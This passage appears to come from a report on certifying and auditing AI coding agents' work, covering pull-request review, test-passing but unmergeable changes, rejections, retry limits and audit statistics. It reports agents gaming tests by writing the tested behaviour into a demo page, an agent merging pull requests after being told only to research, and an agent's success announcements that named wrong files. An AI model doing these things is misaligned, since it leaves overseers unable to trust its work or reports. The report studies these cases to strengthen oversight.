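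Manji notes that Anthropic has review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but doesn't let them approve. The human reviewer still gets the agent's findings, which are most of the benefit, but the queue for human approval doesn't get shorter. An AI approval can sensibly replace a human one where errors are easy to reverse and the tests already cover the criteria. For the payment repair, it should supplement the required human approval.

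### Changes that pass the tests but are unfit to merge

Who approves a change would matter much less if tests were enough to show that it is ready. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often a project's maintainers would merge AI-written changes that had passed its tests.

SWE-bench Verified is a test suite built from real faults in open-source projects, and it runs automated tests on each proposed fix. Four maintainers of three of those projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written while attempting it. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a given change. They accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their reasons.

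Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had actually merged in the past. They accepted only 68 percent. METR used this as the baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI-written changes accepted ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accepted 34 percent of an agent's changes, its adjusted score would be 50 percent.

Even after adjusting for how strict maintainers are with human work, METR concludes that they would not merge roughly half of the test-passing changes. The program's pass rate exceeded the maintainers' acceptance rate by an average of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These averages imply that maintainers rejected about 61 percent of the test-passing changes, or about 42 percent after the adjustment.

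Some rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, so a certifier who relied on the tests would have made a false close. In other cases, the maintainer objected to code quality, such as style or departures from the project's conventions. That is a good reason not to merge, but if the submitter's criteria left out those conventions, the worker may have met every criterion it received.

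The study doesn't show that agents can't produce acceptable changes, because each had a single attempt, whereas human programmers normally get comments and revise their work. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, although METR told them the changes had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. METR found weak signs that the gap was widening, but they largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best of their time. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects rapid progress to close even large gaps, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where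 a single maintainer did all the reviewing. The gap could be much smaller in 2026, but a team can measure its own by recording how often reviewers reject changes that have passed every test.

### More changes than reviewers can read

Human review can catch these problems only if someone has time for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 percent of new pull requests as AI-written.

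The company roughly met its target. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

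The share of pull requests with a silent human approval stayed at about 50 percent. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. A silent approval gives a certifier no evidence of what the reviewer checked, although the reviewer may have read the code and found that it needed no comment.

AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, so reviewers were not simply approving them. He et al. found no increase in the number of review rounds, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found an 11.8 percent increase. The company kept up mainly by letting more changes bypass human review, and late in the period it began approving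 some automatically.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, but engineers reverse a change only when they notice a problem and choose that remedy. The result therefore doesn't establish that the lost reviews had contributed little or that the AI reviewers had replaced them successfully. The researchers consider it evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't exclude undiscovered faults. The company was also unusually committed to AI and set no limit on spending, so its numbers may not be typical.

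### How often agents' changes merge without human review

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in public projects in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14 percent, about the same as for human-written ones.

But for 40.1 percent of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's only if that developer counts as an independent reviewer; otherwise it gets less. Under GitHub's rule for Copilot, that developer does not count. Agarwal and colleagues also point to a study that found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who commented less and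 approved more over time.

Other counts are higher, partly because they measure different things. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found a recorded review on 71 percent of agent-written pull requests. In 58 percent of those, only AI agents or other bots had reviewed the change, so about 30 percent of all agent-written pull requests had a recorded human review. Among human-written changes that had a review, 53 percent had been reviewed only by agents or bots. Some maintainers may also have read the code without leaving a record.

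*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged changes by hand and found no feedback to the agent or correction by a reviewer in 288 of them (79 percent). A careful reviewer may approve a good change without doing either, so 79 percent is an upper limit on the share merged without careful review. The results varied greatly by agent, with reviewers visibly intervening in 29 of 49 changes by Copilot and 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex.

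Maintainers sometimes merge their own changes without approval but don't let agents do the same. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, across five projects, a third party approved 35 percent of agents' pull requests and 53 percent of people's. About 95 percent of the approved pull requests in each group were merged. Without approval, only 12 percent of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 61 percent of people's, which their authors mostly merged themselves.

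### What a merge leaves open

A repair in the main branch doesn't help the owner's customers until someone deploys it to the servers they use. At Bashi AI, 43 of the 71 merges that rested on an agent-submitted approval had reached customers by mid-October. If the issues had been closed at the merge, anyone relying on them to see what was live would have been wrong about the other 28.

Teams may also move their tests to after the merge. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold, and according to Manji, it now runs its automated tests between merge and deployment. A merge there is weaker evidence that a task is done than it is at a company that tests first. The verified close has to come when the team collects the evidence, which may be after the merge.

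Some acceptance criteria depend on services outside the repository, such as those that charge cards or send receipt emails. Pull request reviewers can read the code that calls these services, but they can't see how the services respond.

Tasks that produce no code need a different closing step. If the owner asks an agent to find out why customers pay twice, the result is an explanation, and a merge may mean that something has gone wrong. In August, one of Manji's agents merged two pull requests after being told to do research and take no action. A team can store a written report in its repository and review it through a pull request, which records who approved which version. Tests can't establish that the explanation is true, so someone still has to check it against the server's records.

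### A checklist for the merge

Before the merge, the team gives each acceptance criterion to a test, to a reviewer, or to a named person who will check it afterwards. The later checks cover whatever doesn't exist until someone installs the change. This is how it might look for the payment repair:

| Acceptance criterion | Where to check it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A retry after a lost reply leaves exactly one transaction | Test before the merge | The test passes on the final commit and fails on a copy without the key check |
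| A customer who logs in again and retries with the same key pays once | Test before the merge | A count of database records after a new login |
| Two purchases with different keys remain two transactions | Test before the merge | The new test and all existing tests pass on the final commit |
| The worker has not weakened any existing test | Reviewer's judgment | A named person's approval of every changed test file |
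| The code follows the project's conventions | Reviewer's judgment | A maintainer's approval of the final commit, with no conditions attached |
| The screen makes clear that the customer paid once | Reviewer's judgment | Screenshots that the reviewer takes on the test version |
| Simultaneous retries that reach different copies of the service leave one transaction | After the merge, before deployment | A test on a system that runs several copies |
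| The receipt email won't lead customers to think they paid twice | After the merge, before deployment | Messages from a system that can send email |
| The card company charges once for each transaction | After deployment | A comparison of its charges with the shop's transactions, starting with a few customers |

The evidence in the first six rows is enough to close the repair. The last three rows cover its installation, a separate task that needs its own issue and certifier. The pull request can include "Fixes #12" for the repair and mention the installation issue without a closing keyword, so that the merge leaves that issue open. If the owner prefers a single issue, the description should omit "Fixes", and the certifier should close the issue by hand once the last row has its evidence.

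## Rejected, unanswered and reopened tasks, and audits of closed ones

Suppose the payment repair fails one row of the merge checklist because a customer who logs in again and retries with the same key pays twice. The certifier has to send the repair back with enough detail for the worker to fix it. The task system also needs a rule for what happens if later attempts fail or the certifier never replies.

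### What a rejection should contain

A rejection should name the failed criterion, give an example that anyone can reproduce, and state who has the task next. For the payment repair, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version checked | The identifier of the pull request's last commit |
| Failed criterion | A customer who logs in again and retries with the same key pays once |
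| How to reproduce the fault | Send a $40 payment with key K1, drop the reply, log out, log in, and send the same payment with key K1 |
| Observed result | Two transactions for K1 in the database |
| Required result | One transaction |
| Next owner | The same worker, for the first of three repairs |

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an AI code judge that must supply such an example. If the judge calls a program wrong, it must write a second program that prints an input on which the first one fails. A validator rejects any input the task's rules don't allow. The judge must also test the code as submitted, not a corrected version.

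Vague feedback tends to produce superficial repairs. In a worked example from *FeedbackEval* (2025), a model that was told only that its code was wrong made a cosmetic change and failed again, while a model that saw the test's error message removed the extra argument that had caused the failure.

Measured values can help agents repair failed tasks more than error messages do. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) describes a program that opens a website after a coding agent's change has failed, clicks through it, and reports what it finds, such as a layout setting of "wrap" where the test expected "wrap-reverse". The model MiniMax M2.7 repaired 38 of 66 tasks (57.6 percent) with these observations, and 45.1 percent in a separate run with only the test errors. The comparison is rough because the two runs did not retry the same set of tasks.

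A stronger model, GLM-5, did worse with the extra observations, completing 37.7 percent of all tasks within two attempts, compared with 44.5 percent without them. Chance may explain part of that drop, because two failures on one task end the project and can leave up to 19 later tasks unattempted. But irrelevant detail can also mislead a worker that would have found the fault by itself. In an earlier design, a model summarised the observations before passing them on. On one project it invented a page title and several server errors, and the number of tasks passed at the first attempt fell from 11 to 4 out of 20. The certifier should therefore send the observation itself and leave the diagnosis to the worker.

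A reproducible example also helps the worker show that a rejection is wrong. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a program whose help text omitted an option. A fix added the option to the printed text, as the bug report requested, but failed the test because the test required a function to return the text. An AI judge reported this case, and nobody reran its check. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) detects such tests by running them on the project's official fix. If that fix also fails, the test is too strict. A new task has no official fix, so the certifier has to compare the test with the wording of the criterion.

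### The failing test or only the counterexample

The certifier can give the worker the failing test or, as Sion and April do, only the input, the observed behaviour and the broken guarantee. The test is more convenient because the worker can run it after every change and, for the payment repair, would not have to work out how to drop a server's reply at the right moment. But a worker who has the test may do only what is needed to pass it.

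*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of rejecting a fix, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. The model received 220 proposed fixes that had failed a test generated from the bug report, and it could revise either the fix or the test. When the model could read the test, 22 fixes came to pass it, but 14 of those failed the project's own hidden tests. When it learned only whether the test passed, 14 fixes came to pass and 8 of those failed the hidden tests. Showing the test therefore produced two more fixes that passed the hidden tests and six more that failed them. The numbers are small, and neither group received a counterexample, so the experiment doesn't settle which form of rejection is better.

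Agents can score well on tests without completing the task, even when the tests' code is hidden from them. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were asked to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In 11 runs, agents used the tests but saw only the names of those that passed or failed. All 11 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the agent had written at least part of the tested behaviour into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. Without the tests, agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that scored between 148 and 189.

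Ma and colleagues confirmed the fault by disabling the library's code and running the tests again. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. After a repair, a certifier can disable the code again and check that the tests now fail, just as the payment test has to fail on a copy without the key check.

When a model gets no feedback from hidden tests, it can leave errors uncorrected. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), one model's 55 solutions all passed the visible tests, so the model revised none of them, although five failed hidden tests. More rounds of repair would have changed nothing, because no visible test had failed.

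A counterexample is the better default, since it shows the fault without revealing how the verifier will check the repair. If the fault is hard to reproduce, the certifier can add a read-only script that reproduces that one case. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that discloses more, which shows a hidden test to the repairing agent if the test fails in production. The verifier then has to write a new hidden test, or the hidden set shrinks with every rejection.

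### How many attempts to allow

Some failures need no repair, such as a connection that drops during a test, and a program can run the test again without counting a rejection. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), two automatic repeats, after waits of one and two seconds, were enough for every short fault. In 101 runs with a longer outage, both repeats failed.

The gains from real repairs shrink quickly. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (*Is Three the Magic Number?*, 2026) let three low-cost models make up to ten repairs in several programming tools. Most of the improvement came from the first three or four repairs, and the gain was close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh. In a tool that translates code, the first repair raised the share of completed tasks by 32 percent on average and the second by 1.5 percent. In an ordinary chat about writing tests, the fourth repair still added 13 percent.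 Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the form of the feedback and the tool's design matter more than the model, though stronger models may need fewer attempts.

Models that repair code without outside feedback stall even earlier. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found that these models fixed most of what they could in two passes, then made similar changes in the same places again.

A limit on attempts also reduces the risk of mistaken approvals, since each resubmission gives a fallible reviewer another chance to pass faulty work. Three repairs is therefore a reasonable default, and Bernstein already uses it. The verifier should repeat every check after each repair, because a repair can break what worked before. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, revision made two correct fixes incorrect.

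A rejected task should be changed, reassigned or escalated before the last attempt. Automate It, a service in which people approve agents' posts before publication, tells an agent to alert its operator after two rejections. *QA and Review Loop*, a handbook page for agents that build web pages, forbids retrying a blocked task with identical instructions. The coordinator has to add information, narrow the task or escalate it, and split any task that keeps failing because it is too large. It can also give the task to another worker, along with the earlier feedback. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a reassigned task could keep passing between barely qualified workers, and suggest waiting periods and rising fees to discourage this. They would let a system reassign reversible work automatically, but have it stop or call a person when the failed work is critical and irreversible.

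If the last repair also fails, the task should end as "unverified". The record should include the reason, such as a criterion that still fails, evidence that nobody could obtain, or a certifier who didn't answer. It should also include the name of the person who decides whether to abandon the work, arrange a better check, or accept the risk in writing. Until that person decides, the result may not be used in other tasks as finished work. For the payment repair, the branch stays unmerged and issue 12 stays open, with a note that three repairs have failed.

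ERC-8183, a payment standard drafted by Crapis and colleagues, has no separate state for a job whose evaluator never responded. It treats an expired job like a rejected one, and a developer commenting on the draft objects that this rules out useful ways of handling the two differently. A separate state would keep an evaluator's silence from looking like a judgment that the work was bad.

### When the certifier never answers

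*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 unmerged pull requests by coding agents and found that 228 had closed without any meaningful human response. The paper gives this as 38 percent, but 38 of the 600 pull requests were no longer accessible, so the share is 41 percent of the 562 that could be classified.

Other studies sorted cases differently, so their counts differ, but they also show that a closed pull request is poor evidence of bad work. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 64.1 percent of agents' rejected pull requests had no explanation. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* attributes only 35.7 percent of 353 rejections to a visible failure by the agent. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that 9.2 percent of unmerged bug fixes had been closed automatically for inactivity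 and another 4.6 percent had received no review although the agent had requested one.

Workers also abandon tasks, though apparently less often than certifiers do. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 3.8 percent of the rejected pull requests that had received human feedback were abandoned. At Automate It, a task claimed by an agent never times out, so it stays in progress until the agent finishes it or a person deletes it. A task system needs deadlines for workers as well as certifiers.

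Three rules can settle what happens when the certifier's deadline passes.

| Rule | Result of silence | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | The task closes and the worker gets paid | The submitter, who may pay for faulty work and build on it |
| Automatic expiry | The task ends without acceptance and the submitter gets a refund | The worker, who may lose payment for good work |
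| Escalation | The decision passes to another named certifier | Both, since the submitter waits for the result and the worker for payment |

Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, automatically accepts fixed-price work and releases the money if the client doesn't respond within 14 days of receiving the work. If the client requests changes, the 14 days restart when the freelancer resubmits. Automatic acceptance protects freelancers from clients who have lost interest, and it is fair when the client can easily check the work. But it closes the task without a check, so the record should read "accepted without review" rather than "verified".

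ERC-8183 uses expiry, but when Sun and colleagues tested the standard's sample contract, they found that the evaluator can still accept the work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund. Who gets the money then depends on whether the acceptance or the refund claim reaches the contract first. They also tested two stricter versions, which require the evaluator to decide before the deadline.

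Letting an unanswered request expire makes more sense before an agent acts than after. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, refers any planned action that breaks a rule to a person for a decision. If nobody answers within a time limit, 30 minutes by default, the request lapses without approval. The agent loses time, but it hasn't yet spent money or produced work that someone must pay for.

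The system should escalate the payment repair, because accepting it automatically could lead to customers being charged twice, and letting it expire could discard a good repair. The system could remind the owner after one day, pass the decision to a second programmer after two, and mark the task "unverified" after five. The second programmer must agree to this role beforehand and must not have worked on the repair. The worker shouldn't resubmit the same work to get attention, since duplicates only lengthen the queue.

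### Defects found after closing

Suppose a customer reports a double charge two weeks after the repair task was closed. The certifier should first find out whether the result met the approved criteria at that time. If the customer had logged in again before retrying, the repair failed one of those criteria, so the closure was false and the task should reopen with the original criteria.

If the card company has since changed how it handles keys, the repair may have been correct at the time, and the work now needed is a new task with its own criteria and a link to the old one. The same applies if no criterion covered the fault, or if the owner had accepted the risk in writing, as she might have for simultaneous retries. Reopening the old task in these cases would mean blaming the worker for a requirement it never had. Where a closed task cannot change state, as in Bernstein and A2A, a linked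 correction task has to take the place of reopening.

When a closure turns out to be false, the earlier verdict stays on record. The certifier adds a new entry recording the error, who found the defect and when. If the new entry replaced the old one, nobody could tell which decisions had relied on the false closure or how often that certifier had been wrong. The error should count against the certifier's reputation as well as the worker's.

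The certifier also has to recheck tasks that built on the defective one, because later workers are unlikely to have noticed the defect. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents on software that grows in stages and found that they did not notice earlier errors in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15 percent of its actions on testing, regardless of whether the previous stage had failed or passed.

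### Disputes over subjective criteria

Checking again does little to settle a dispute when the submitter and worker agree on the facts but disagree about quality. For example, the owner may think the screen shown after a retry is confusing, while the worker's operator thinks it is clear. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, a challenge that a program can't resolve goes to a panel of human experts or AI agents, which decides who gets the money.

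If the only criterion is that a screen "looks clear", a panel will replace the owner's taste with its own. It is better to agree on a test beforehand, for example that at least nine of ten people who haven't seen the screen before can correctly state how many times they have paid. The panel can then decide whether the test was fair, but it shouldn't add requirements.

For a logo or a piece of writing, there may be no such test. The submitter should then decide by her own preference, but the agreement should limit the number of revisions and set the payment due if she still dislikes the result. Upwork lets clients release part of the agreed sum, so the two sides can settle without deciding who was right. A panel is rarely worth its cost for a $20 job. The worker's record should show a disagreement over taste, not a failed task.

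### A re-check of ten "PASS" claims

Reopened tasks reveal only the defects somebody noticed. To find the others, an auditor has to inspect closed tasks that nobody has complained about. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, did something close to this in October 2026 on AITRAP, a running system in which 19 agents work on a shared tree of problems.

One coordinating agent repairs the system's code and announces each repair to the others. The researchers found 18 distinct repairs in 179 announcements that the agent had declared successful. Ten of these named a code change that a program could look for, such as a guard against unsafe web requests. The program found the expected code in the named file for six of the ten, and the other four (40 percent) failed the check.

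By Lei and Lei's own breakdown, the code for all four repairs existed somewhere, although their summary counts it as absent in two cases. In two cases, the code was in a different file from the one named. In a third, it was in a folder that the program hadn't searched. In the fourth, it was in the searched files, and Lei and Lei could not reconstruct why it had failed their check. The audit mostly found announcements that gave the wrong location, which is still a problem for an agent that relies on the announcement to find a safeguard.

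Another of their tests required the file's last change to be no earlier than the announcement, and three claims failed. This result is hard to interpret because an honest agent that finishes a repair and then announces it will also fail, unless someone edits the file again.

With ten claims, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from 12 to 74 percent. The ten were all the code claims in the system, so the interval is only a rough guide to future claims there. The researchers operate the coordinating agent, so they were checking their own system. They looked for code in the right file but did not run it, so the six successes are not verified repairs.

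### How to audit closed tasks

An audit needs a complete list of closed tasks, including those that closed automatically. The auditor picks tasks from the list at random and repeats the checks on the exact version of the work that was closed, using the criteria approved at the time. The auditor should be neither the worker nor the original certifier, and should not see the earlier verdict until the new one is recorded. The lost check in the AITRAP audit is a reason to write down each condition, and where the program will look, before running the program.

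Suppose the auditor checks n tasks and finds no false close. If the true rate of false closes is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Closed tasks checked, with no false close | 95% upper bound on the false-close rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

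Dividing 3 by the number of tasks audited gives nearly the same bound and is quicker to calculate. At 20 minutes a task, lowering the bound from 5 to 1 percent lengthens the audit from 20 hours to 100. A single false close among the 60 tasks would raise the bound to 7.7 percent.

These bounds assume that the auditor recognises every false close. If the auditor detects only 80 percent of them, a clean sample of 60 gives a bound of 6.1 percent instead of 4.9. Sixty correct file renames are no evidence about payment changes, so the auditor should sample each kind of task separately and check every task of a rare kind where mistakes do serious harm. After a change of worker or reviewer model, the auditor has to start the count again. Inspecting suspicious tasks will usually find more faults per hour than random sampling, but it can't be used to estimate the overall rate of false closes.

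Three measures describe how well the closing procedure works. Suppose workers submit 130 results, each for a different task. The verifier accepts 80, of which 4 are faulty, and rejects 30, of which 9 met every criterion. Nobody reviews the other 20, so the system accepts them automatically, and 6 of them are faulty.

| Measure | What to count | Divided by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-close rate | Tasks closed as complete whose results did not meet the criteria at closing | All tasks closed as complete | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
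| Wrongful-rejection rate | Rejected results that met every criterion | All rejected results | 9 ÷ 30 = 30% |
| Share of closures actually checked | Closures with a recorded check of the final version by someone other than the worker | All tasks closed as complete | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |

A team that left out the automatic acceptances would report a false-close rate of 5 percent, half the true figure. Measuring the wrongful-rejection rate requires a second random sample, drawn from the rejections. This rate differs from the share of good work that the verifier blocks, which is 9 of 85 here, or 11 percent. Sion and April's figure of 14 correct programs blocked out of 15 is a share of good work blocked.

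The team should publish the number of "unverified" tasks beside these rates. Otherwise it could lower its false-close rate by closing only the easy tasks and leaving the hard ones unresolved.
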